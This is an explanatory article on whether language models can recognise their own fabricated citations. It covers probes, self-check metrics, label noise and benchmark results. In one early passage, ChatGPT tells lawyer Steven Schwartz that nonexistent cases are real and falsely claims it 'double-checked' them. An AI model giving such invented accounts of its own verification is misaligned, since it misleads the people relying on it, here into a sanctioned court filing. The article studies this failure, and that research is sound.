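# Whether language models know when a reference they generated is fabricated

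## What it means for a model to know that a reference is fabricated

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write references to books, papers and court cases that do not exist. A fabricated reference tends to look complete, with a sensible title, plausible names, a year and a place of publication, but anyone with a catalogue or a search engine can expose it. It is less clear whether the model that wrote the reference could detect the fabrication without a search engine or database. Researchers test this in several ways, from asking the model directly to examining the numbers it computes internally. Any such test that uses only the model is a self-check.

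In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, tried the simplest self-check, which is to ask the model whether its reference is real. He was representing a man suing the airline Avianca and had asked ChatGPT for precedents. It supplied several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and they went into a court filing on 1 March. At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". According to Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), ChatGPT responded that the cases it had supplied were real and could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the standard legal databases. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* found no party of that name in its electronic records, which go back to 2010. Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

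ChatGPT wrongly told Schwartz that the cases were real, but it is less certain when he asked. In May, Schwartz's *Affidavit* (2023) stated that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he asked before relying on the cases. His declaration two weeks later, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, says that he asked after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel held the conflict between the two statements against him.

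ChatGPT also gave a reason for its answer, which was that "double-checking" had shown that the case "does indeed exist", according to screenshots transcribed in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023). Willison points out that ChatGPT had no means of double-checking anything. When Willison asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a summary of *Varghese*, it sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes apologized that it could find no information about the case. One answer is therefore weak evidence of what information a model has.

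### Writing a reference from memory

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats. What the model retains from training is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. It has no stored list of documents to consult. Training usually makes the right surname very probable after a famous title and the word "by". After an obscure title, the probability may be spread over many plausible names, and the output will include one of them unless the model generates a statement of uncertainty instead.

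Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, describe how generating text one token at a time can commit a model to a statement it lacks the information to complete. A sentence about the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine may begin "Tiztoutine has a population of", because descriptions of towns often do, and then a number has to follow whether or not the training text contained one. They give two further causes of false statements. The probability of a correct continuation may be split among many phrasings, so that a single wrong phrasing is more likely than any of them, and random sampling will sometimes select a bad token.

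*Varghese* looks like the product of such a process, because its parts are likely enough given the surrounding text but the case does not exist. ChatGPT's text names a panel of three real judges, but one of them sits on a different appeals court. The docket number has the right form but belongs to another case. The text also cites a 2008 appeals decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, when the real *Zicherman* is a 1996 Supreme Court ruling.

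Judging a finished title is a different task from producing one. Psychologists distinguish recall, such as remembering a name, from recognition, such as picking it out of a list. *Graceful forgetting* (2025), a paper on memory, treats the contents of memory as a probability distribution. Recall draws a sample from the distribution, and recognition evaluates it at a supplied item. This description fits a language model almost literally, but the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. In one of Azaria and Mitchell's examples, a model gave "The Earth is flat" more than ten thousand times the probability of "The world is round and rotates".

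Recognition should still be easier than production. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, note that a verdict is a choice between a couple of tokens, while an answer is a whole sequence, and each token adds to the difficulty. A ten-token author list with a 90% chance of being right at each token comes out right only about 35% of the time. They trained eight open models on sentences stating made-up facts, such as an imaginary cure for an imaginary disease, and tracked when each model could produce a fact and when it could confirm it. The models learned to confirm facts before they could produce them, often scoring well above chance on confirmation when production was near zero. The ability to confirm facts also survived later training on unrelated material better. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were likewise better at confirming share prices and basketball scores than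 at producing them.

Other work finds that models can store facts they fail to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the source passage up to that point. Frontier models encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked ordinary questions. Questions that reversed the order in the source were harder to answer, but not when they were multiple choice. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) similarly reports that after specialised training, exact-match accuracy on trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. So a model that gets a paper's authors wrong may still recognise its title.

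It is unclear how far this helps with fabricated references. A multiple-choice test includes the right answer among its options, but a person checking one doubtful reference has no such list. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply, and even their largest model was biased against choosing that option. The kind of falsehood also matters. Davidson and colleagues observe that a model asked for the capital of France will reject "Banana" far more readily than "London". A fabricated reference is plausible in the way "London" is, since the model wrote it because it was likely. Finally, a model may fail to recognise a title because nobody wrote the work, or because the work is obscure or newer than the model's training text, so this failure does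 not distinguish fabricated references from real ones.

### Three senses of "know"

Claims that a model "knows" its references are fabricated can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a model knows that a reference is fabricated if it responds differently to real and fabricated references. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses "know" in this sense, for models that often name correctly who wrote a real work but contradict themselves about who wrote an invented one. Testing for this knowledge requires references that someone has independently established as real or fabricated. The model that generated them is then questioned about each one, and its answers for the two groups are compared. A model that answers "no" to every fabricated reference has not shown that it can tell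 the difference if it also answers "no" to the real ones. Knowledge in this sense does not require awareness or even belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, treats consistent answers across related questions as a sign of belief, but it acknowledges that people dispute whether language models have beliefs.

A model might also carry the distinction in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, even when its answers are wrong. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a reference is fabricated. The probe has to work on references it wasn't trained on, preferably from a different subject. It also has to beat a classifier that sees only the text, because some fabricated titles may be recognizable from their wording. Researchers disagree about what such probes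 detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge and not truthfulness. This objection is weaker for references than for statements in general, since whether the model remembers the work is close to what one wants to find out. But a fabricated title made of familiar pieces may trigger recall of the real works it resembles.

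The strongest claim is that the model can use the information when it writes or reports. A successful probe does not establish this, because it shows that the researcher's classifier can read the signal, which the model's own later computations may ignore. Evidence of use has to come from the output, such as whether the model drops fabricated references more often than real ones when it is allowed to omit doubtful ones, or whether its verdict on a reference changes when an experimenter alters the relevant activations. Azaria and Mitchell remark that "understanding" afterwards that a statement is false does not stop a model from generating it. Similarly, a model can judge a title only after generating it, though it could still flag the reference in the next sentence. Information that the model has but does not express is latent knowledge, and whether fabrication involves any depends on what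 the model can do with the information as well as on what its activations contain.

ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese* was a failure of the model's answers on one occasion. It leaves open what a probe would have found.

### Measuring a self-check

Most self-checks give each reference a score, such as the share of ten repeated answers in which the model affirms that the work exists. The check then flags every reference below a chosen cut-off as fabricated. The detection rate is the share of fabricated references it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real references it flags. Raising the cut-off can raise either rate but never lower it.

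Suppose a check scores four real references 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four fabricated ones 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If it rejects every reference scoring below 0.5, it catches three of the four fabrications and wrongly rejects one of the four real references, for a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 eliminates the false alarms but lets half the fabrications through. Raising it to just above 0.8 catches all four fabrications but wrongly rejects two real references.

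The AUC, or area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, sums up performance over every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a random real reference scores higher than a random fabricated one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one real and one fabricated reference. The real references scored 1.0 and 0.9 each outscore all four fabricated ones, the one scored 0.6 outscores all but the one at 0.8, and the one scored 0.3 outscores two. The real reference scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81.

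An AUC of 0.81 is well above chance, but the check can still mislead the person using it. One fabricated reference scores 0.8, higher than half the real ones, so a user who checks it would be falsely reassured, much as Schwartz was. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every score moved halfway towards 1, the real references would score 1.0, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.65 and the fabricated ones 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.55. The order would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.81, but a user who treats anything over 0.5 as real would now accept all eight.

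The check's usefulness also depends on how common fabrication is. Suppose it is applied to 200 references, with the original scores and the cut-off of 0.5. If half are fabricated, the check passes 75 real references and 25 fabricated ones, so a quarter of the references it passes are fabricated. If only 20 are fabricated, it flags 15 of them along with 45 real ones, so three out of four warnings are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, but in the second, calling every reference real would be 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of always guessing the more common answer before they credit a model with useful verification.

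### Early results on self-knowledge

Researchers were studying whether models can assess their own output before the work on references began. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, mathematics, story completion and programming. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were typically near 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the answers were right. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved its performance on short answers. Models of every size were also better at separating correct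 from incorrect answers when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones, possibly because a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between correct and incorrect.

In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. On new trivia questions, the predictions separated those the model would get right from those it would get wrong with an AUC of 0.86. A predictor trained only on trivia had an AUC of 0.61 on story completion. To test whether the predictors were just learning how hard a question is for anyone, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that the predictions depended at least partly on the model itself.

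Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a model's activations indicate if a statement is true. They fed two open models 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", then trained a classifier on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with labelled examples in the prompt, averaged about 54%, as did a classifier trained on text representations from BERT, another language model. The activations seem to have held information that neither the model's answers nor the wording alone revealed.

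Azaria and Mitchell's harder test is closer to the case of references, because OPT-6.7b wrote the statements itself. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.76 on 245 of these statements, but it was right only 64% of the time with the usual cut-off of 0.5. It labeled about 70% of the statements true when only 49% were, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was accepting anything that sounded plausible. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%. They chose that value using 30% of the statements, which they had set aside and human judges had already labeled. Someone checking a single doubtful citation doesn't have a set of labeled examples like this.

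## Collecting references and labelling them real or fabricated

A self-check's score depends on which references are in the test set and on how each one came to count as real or fabricated.

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in the ACM Computing Classification System, a standard list of computer science topics. They asked six models (GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2) for the titles of five existing references on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks, and labelled it fabricated if the search returned nothing and real otherwise. By this measure, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the middle-sized Llama 2 model 76.7%.

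To test the labels, four computer scientists went through 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. They were told to accept an exact match, or one close enough to look like ordinary human error. One agreed with Bing on all 100 titles and the other three on 99.

That agreement covers only GPT-4, and a quoted Bing search can return inexact matches. Agrawal and colleagues print 30 of the titles that Bing found for each of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. All 30 of GPT-4's match a real title exactly, but four of ChatGPT's do not. "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" counted as real because of what looks like a news headline about an entanglement breakthrough. Another was only the opening words of a much longer title, although the annotators had agreed in advance to label a similarly shortened title fabricated. Bing also apparently missed a real title. It found nothing for GPT-4's "Intellectual Property Law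 and Policy in the Digital Economy", but a manual search found a work listed under that exact title. The labels for the weaker models may therefore be somewhat less than 99% accurate. Nobody can rerun the procedure as it was, because Microsoft scheduled the Bing search interface for retirement on 11 August 2025, as PPC Land (2025) reported.

### Real works and remembered works

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish a statement that is grounded in the training data from one that is correct. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is grounded, since plenty of text repeats it, but it is false. A model could also, by luck, write the title of a real paper that was never in its training data. A search engine can show whether a work exists, which is enough for checking a bibliography. For someone studying what the model knows, though, the search result is only a proxy for whether the model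 has seen the work.

For titles that a model generates, a web search is probably a good substitute for checking the training data. Publishers want people to find their papers, so a search should find nearly every title in the training data, and most titles are too specific to appear on the web by accident. Agrawal and colleagues report that a model rarely produces, by chance, the title of a real paper missing from its training data, though they could not confirm this without access to that data.

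It works less well for titles from elsewhere, because an ordinary bibliography may well contain a paper the model has never seen. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) searched two open collections of training text for 6,048 real papers, looking for each title together with its first author. Papers with four citations or fewer were almost absent. These counts are noisy because they change with capitalisation and punctuation. Outsiders also can't make them for the leading models, because the companies behind those models do not disclose their training data. The number of Google results is not a reliable substitute. A search for an uncited article called "Is this tragic or comic", with its author's name, gave 49.3 million hits.

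A title can also appear in the training data even though the work does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that four large repositories would take in about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025 alone. Search engines pick these up. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (aarontay, 2025) discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, and the site Information Matters explains that services like Google Scholar collect citations found inside other papers as well as publications. Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference that several papers had cited would pass their check.

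Models do not yet seem to copy published fabrications often. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked for a missing reference. In 50 of the passages, the original reference was a published fabrication. The models' replacements had little in common with the published ones, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped.

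### References that are partly right

A title alone either belongs to a real work or does not, but a full reference also has authors, a venue, a year and often a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), and any of these can be wrong even when the work is real.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, requesting 5, 10 or 15 at a time. They looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, using its DOI if it had one. Otherwise they searched by title and took the best of ten matches, judged by title, first author and year. They then labelled each field of the reference correct or incorrect, and judged the whole reference supported, partial or unsupported.

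A catalogue can lack a real paper, or list the published version of something the model cited as a preprint. So in a second pass, GPT-5.4-mini used web search to recheck every reference labelled partial or unsupported in the first pass. It did not recheck references accepted in the first pass, so any errors among those remained. Two expert annotators then reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them.

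Author lists were by far the least accurate field. When asked for 15 references, every model got the authors right in less than 14% of them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had the most fully correct references, and the range across all nine models.

| Field correct, 15 references requested | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 40.2% | 10.9–40.2% |
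| Authors | 13.1% | 3.4–13.3% |
| Year | 40.6% | 21.5–40.6% |
| Venue | 38.6% | 12.5–38.6% |
| DOI | 53.5% | 6.4–53.5% |
| All five | 8.0% | 0.4–8.0% |

About 40% of this model's references have a title that exists, but only 8% are correct in every field. A single label of real or fabricated doesn't show which of these standards was used, or that about a third of the references have a real title but an error in another field.

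The DOI figure is odd, because a model seems unlikely to give the right DOI for a work more often than the right title. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the title was the most accurate field of real citations and the DOI the least. Some DOIs may have been counted as correct because they lead to a real paper, though not the one in the title. The author figures are easier to trust, because other work finds the same weakness.

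Topaz and colleagues found that newer and larger models also cite real papers with some of the details wrong. They called a reference verifiable if its title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to that paper, which was true of 30.9% of 24,518 responses. Among these, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was real and the co-authors were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly equal shares of verifiable references, 77.6% and 76.6%, so they would look about equally reliable if references were labelled only by whether the paper exists. But Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of its verifiable references and Sonnet in 28.7%.

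A reference that lists invented co-authors for a real paper still counts as real, because the work exists. In a self-check, the model should accept the reference if asked whether the work exists, but reject it if asked whether the author list is right. If the reference has only one label, one of these correct answers will be marked wrong.

Zhong and colleagues grade how far a generated author list differs from the true one, rather than marking every list with an error as wrong. They divide the number of wrong and missing names by the number of distinct names in the two lists combined. Suppose a paper has four authors, and a model gives the first correctly and invents three more. Three names are wrong, three are missing and one matches, so the error is 6/7, or 0.86. If the model instead omits one of the four and invents nobody, the error is 0.25.

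### Whose fabrications are in the set

Test items can come from the model under test, from another model, or from altered real references. Testing whether a model knows about its own fabrications requires its own output. The parameters that led it to generate a fabricated title may also lead it to accept that title as real, which is less of a worry when another model fabricated the title. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones, which suggests that the source matters.

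Using each model's own output means that every model faces a different test. Agrawal and colleagues kept their six sets of references separate, so GPT-4's score is based on its own 468 fabrications and Llama 2's on others that may be easier to spot. A difference in AUC between two models can therefore reflect differences in the references as well as in the models' knowledge.

The request also affects how many of the collected references are fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and all ten fabricated more when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Topic matters even more. In Chen and colleagues' data, one model's share of correct titles ranged from near zero on some topics to over 90% on others. The number requested also matters, because the first two references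 in a list were more reliable than the rest.

Some prompts leave the model no way to decline. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) describes one that required GPT-4.1 to return only structured records, which in effect ruled out "I don't know". Letting a model decline changes which references are collected. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. If it tends to decline where it is least sure, the remaining fabrications are the ones it is worst at recognising. A self-check would then look weaker on Opus 4.8 than on a model forced to answer, even if both had the same information.

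The real references in such a set are also unusual, because models mostly recall famous papers. The real works that the models in Naser's study cited had median citation counts between 359 and 1,133, depending on the model. In the 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues collected, the median was 7. A check that only recognises famous titles could therefore do very well on a model's own output but reject much of an ordinary bibliography.

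In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) use the other two sources, along with some fabrications from published papers, to build a benchmark for tools that verify citations. They made most of their false entries by altering real ones, for example by swapping author lists or turning *Attention Is All You Need* into "Attention Is All You Want". They asked GPT-5.1 to invent others, but it sometimes recalled a real paper instead, and they discarded about 12% of its entries as too close to real papers.

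Altering real entries lets an experimenter change one field at a time and see which changes a check misses. But a model that rejects "Attention Is All You Want" has shown that it remembers a very famous title, which is a different ability from recognising that a title it invented belongs to no real work. Altered entries also differ from most fabrications in practice. Of 72 false citations that Kim and colleagues took from studies of published papers, 40 were complete inventions with realistic details. Real cases usually had several defects at once, which was rare among altered entries. Many altered entries also cite an existing work with a wrong detail, so they are not fabricated references. Which tool ranked first depended on whether such entries counted as errors.

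### How wrong labels change the score

A label can be wrong even when it is based on how the entry was made. Kim and colleagues audited their benchmark and found that 27 entries they had labelled as hallucinated in one part of it were real papers.

Naser's labels give usable error rates. He compared each reference with three databases and gave it a score out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on authors and year. He labelled a reference confirmed if it scored 80 or more and hallucinated if it scored below 65. He then had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each group. All the confirmed references were real, but so were 8 of those labelled hallucinated.

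Suppose a perfect self-check, one that scores every real reference above every fabricated one, runs on those 150 references. Pairing each reference labelled real with each one labelled fabricated gives 75 × 75 = 5,625 pairs. In 67 × 75 = 5,025 of them, both labels are right, and the check scores the reference labelled real higher. In the other 600, both references are actually real, so the check can do no better than chance and scores the one labelled real higher in about 300. Its measured AUC is therefore 5,325/5,625, or 0.95, although its true AUC is 1. If it flags exactly the 67 references that are actually fabricated, its measured detection rate is 67/75, or 89%.

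Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the general rule. Let α be the share of items labelled real that are in fact fabricated, and β the share of items labelled fabricated that are in fact real. Then

measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

A perfect check can therefore have a measured AUC of at most 1 − (α + β)/2. If 1% of the labels in each group are wrong, roughly what the experts' agreement with Bing suggests for GPT-4, the maximum is 0.99. If 7% in each group are wrong, as Chen and colleagues' 93% agreement might imply, the maximum is 0.93, and a check with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.84.

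The rule assumes that mislabelled real papers get the same range of scores as other real papers. For references this is doubtful, because the papers that databases miss are likely to be obscure, and a model is likely to have retained little about obscure papers. If the check gives Naser's 8 mislabelled papers the same low score as the 67 fabrications, and gives the other 75 real references higher scores, its measured AUC is 1. With the labels corrected, 75 of the 83 real references score higher than every fabrication and 8 tie, so the true AUC is (75 + 4)/83, or 0.95, which is lower than the measured one. To find out whether wrong labels raise or lower the measured AUC in practice, someone has to search by hand for the references labelled fabricated and see how the check scored the ones that turn out to be real.

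## Asking the model whether the reference exists

In a direct query, the user gives the model a reference and asks whether it exists, as Schwartz did with ChatGPT. Agrawal and colleagues turned this into a scored test with three versions of the question. The simplest is only whether the reference exists. A longer version adds that a language model or an assistant produced the reference, because chatbots can lean towards one answer depending on how a question is phrased. The longest also includes other references for comparison, an idea from Kadavath and colleagues.

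One answer is weak evidence, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten per title for each version. They set the temperature to 1, which makes a model draw each token according to the probabilities it has computed, instead of always picking the most probable token as it would at temperature 0. If a model gives "yes" a 70% probability, about seven of its ten answers should be "yes". The score is the share of answers containing "yes". All other answers, including blanks, count as "no". This score approximates the model's probability of "yes" for systems like ChatGPT that returned only text, without probabilities. The score is coarse because ten answers allow only eleven possible values. For example, a title with a 97% chance of "yes" and one with a 99.9% chance will usually both score 1.

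With the simplest question, GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.887 on the titles it had generated. Longer versions of the question did no better for GPT-4, although the one with comparisons used prompts about four times as long.

The other models in this 2023 study did worse. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking who wrote the reference worked better than asking whether it exists. Agrawal and colleagues found none of their methods effective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models. Larger models generally did better.

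Direct queries failed most noticeably on fabricated titles that sound routine, such as those of surveys and book chapters. A model may generate the title "A survey on [topic]" and then answer "yes" when asked if that survey exists. Most established topics have a survey, so "yes" is a reasonable guess when the model has no information beyond the topic.

### Twelve newer models

Kim and colleagues directly asked twelve newer models whether references in their HALLMARK benchmark were valid. The most recent models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, from March and April 2026. The models had no search tools and judged 1,119 references, of which 513 were correct and 606 were false. The prompt gave the whole record, including the authors, venue, year and any DOI, and listed fourteen kinds of error to look for. Each model answered once at temperature 0, choosing "valid", "hallucinated" or "uncertain"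 and giving a confidence between 0 and 1.

Of the 606 false references in the test, 410 are real records with a detail altered, so the detection rates below partly measure memory for bibliographic details rather than knowledge of whether a work exists. Both rates leave out "uncertain" answers.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
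| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch almost the same share of false references, but DeepSeek also rejects seven in ten correct ones. A check that flagged references at random would flag equal shares of false and correct ones, so the gap between these shares is more informative than either share alone. The gap is 75 percentage points for Opus, 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 for DeepSeek. Four smaller models, Qwen3 versions with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had almost no gap because they flagged at least 95% of all the references, including at least 97.5% of the false ones and 94% of the correct ones.

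The confidence figures are useful for some models. Ranking references by them gives an AUC of 0.93 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.90 for Opus 4.7, but only 0.61 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Setting aside the tenth of verdicts in which Opus was least confident lowers its false-alarm rate from 15.4% to 9.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B both had a median confidence of 0.95 whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence can't be used to identify doubtful verdicts.

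Most models had trouble detecting real titles attached to the wrong authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Opus 4.7 caught 94% of the swapped author lists, GPT-5.1 45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11%. A model must recall the exact record to catch these errors, but it can reject a badly formed DOI or a future publication year even if it has no information about the paper.

GPT-5.1 made up ninety of the false references for the benchmark. It flagged 65.6% of these, compared with 84.6% of the altered records and 41.1% of the correct references. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 72.2% of them, hardly more than the 70.2% of correct references it flagged, so its verdicts had almost no value here. Qwen3-235B did somewhat better, flagging 73.0% of them and 53.3% of the correct references. GPT-5.1's inventions were harder for all three models to detect than the altered records, so GPT-5.1's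 difficulty may have more to do with how plausible the references are than with having written them. GPT-5.1 was also told to invent these references, so they are not failed attempts to remember something.

The published rates can go out of date even when a model's name stays the same. Kim and colleagues queried Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026, with the same prompt, references and settings. Its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%, and its false-alarm rate from 7.2% to 15.4%. Sonnet 4.6 changed in the same direction. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in the online service behind the models' names.

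The rate of false alarms also depends on the kind of literature. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the correct references in the main set, which come mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, but only 10.5% of correct biomedical references from the same years. Qwen3-235B's rate was higher on the biomedical references (97.4%) than on the main set (53.3%). Most of the twelve models also raise far more false alarms on papers published after their training cutoff.

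### How much the wording matters

Kim and colleagues tested four wordings of the prompt on four models, using 150 of the references: the full prompt, one without the list of errors, one that encouraged the model to answer "uncertain" when unsure, and one with shortened instructions. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Full prompt | No list of errors | "Uncertain" encouraged | Shortened |
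|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.9% / 12.1% | 74.4% / 10.1% | 66.7% / 1.5% | 75.9% / 7.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.4% / 58.0% | 80.2% / 42.0% | 80.0% / 25.0% | 72.0% / 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.5% / 89.9% | 93.8% / 76.8% | 87.2% / 60.0% | 88.9% / 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% / 13.0% | 37.0% / 8.7% | 38.3% / 8.7% | 32.1% / 10.1% |

Changing the prompt's wording changed the false-alarm rate by up to 37 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 30 for DeepSeek, 11 for Sonnet and 4 for Gemini. Every alternative to the full prompt lowered both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate for every model. The full prompt lists fourteen ways a reference can be wrong, which seems to make models more suspicious of all references, including correct ones.

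The prompt's wording changed how well the verdicts separated real references from fabricated ones, as well as how readily a model said "hallucinated", so adjusting a cut-off would not fully correct for it. Encouraging "uncertain" answers widened the gap between GPT-5.1's detection and false-alarm rates from 33 percentage points to 55, but narrowed Sonnet's from 79 to 65. Some of GPT-5.1's improvement came from answering "uncertain" for 19% of the references, which both rates exclude.

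The order of the models was much more stable across wordings. Under the full prompt, Sonnet had the highest F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and Gemini had the lowest. The order was the same under the other wordings, except that GPT-5.1 scored 0.001 higher than Sonnet under one of them. This suggests that the ranking is dependable for choosing between very different models, but four models are too few to show that the order of closely matched ones would also hold.

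Kim and colleagues also used an automated search to find a better prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On 831 references that the search had not used, the new prompt cut Haiku's false-alarm rate from 46.8% to 22.4%, but its detection rate also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%. The new prompt improved Haiku's verdicts overall, but Opus 4.7 with the ordinary prompt still did better on the same references, with a false-alarm rate of 20.5% and a detection rate of 90.0%.

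The amount of information in the question also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false-alarm rate rose from 14.5% to 33.3% when Kim and colleagues removed the authors from each record, and to 50.0% when they removed the title instead. A query that supplies only a title, as Agrawal and colleagues' did, may therefore make real works harder to recognise than a query with the full record would.

### References that ChatGPT actually wrote

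Because altered records are unlike most fabrications, Kim and colleagues also used references that William Walters and Esther Wilder had collected in 2023. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics across the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences, then checked every reference by hand. Kim and colleagues kept 341 references to journal articles, of which 172 were correct, 139 cited articles that do not exist, and 30 cited real articles with a wrong title, author list or journal.

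Four of the twelve models judged them, again without search. All the real articles came out before the models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Nonexistent articles flagged | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.4% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 86.0% |

Sonnet 4.6's result is the best evidence here that a model can recognise a fabricated reference from memory. It flagged nearly all the nonexistent articles and few of the correct references, and answered "uncertain" for only 15 of the 341. The correct references may have been easy, though, because they were the ones GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had recalled, and models mostly recall well-known work. Sonnet was also judging other models' fabrications, so the result does not show that it would recognise its own.

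Sonnet did much worse on real articles with the wrong authors, catching 18% of them, although there were only 12 in the set. This helps explain why its overall detection rate was 94% on references from GPT-3.5 but 58% on those from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer articles, so a larger share of its errors were wrong details on real ones.

### A test in which models did worse than guessing

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a far more negative conclusion. They gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, one at a time, and asked whether each was a real publication with an accurate title, author list, year and venue. On average the models judged 38 of the 100 correctly, accepting about 15 of the valid references and rejecting about 23 of the invalid ones. Only Baidu's ERNIE got more than half right, with 56. It rejected all 50 invalid references but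 also 44 of the valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4 got the fewest right, with 27.

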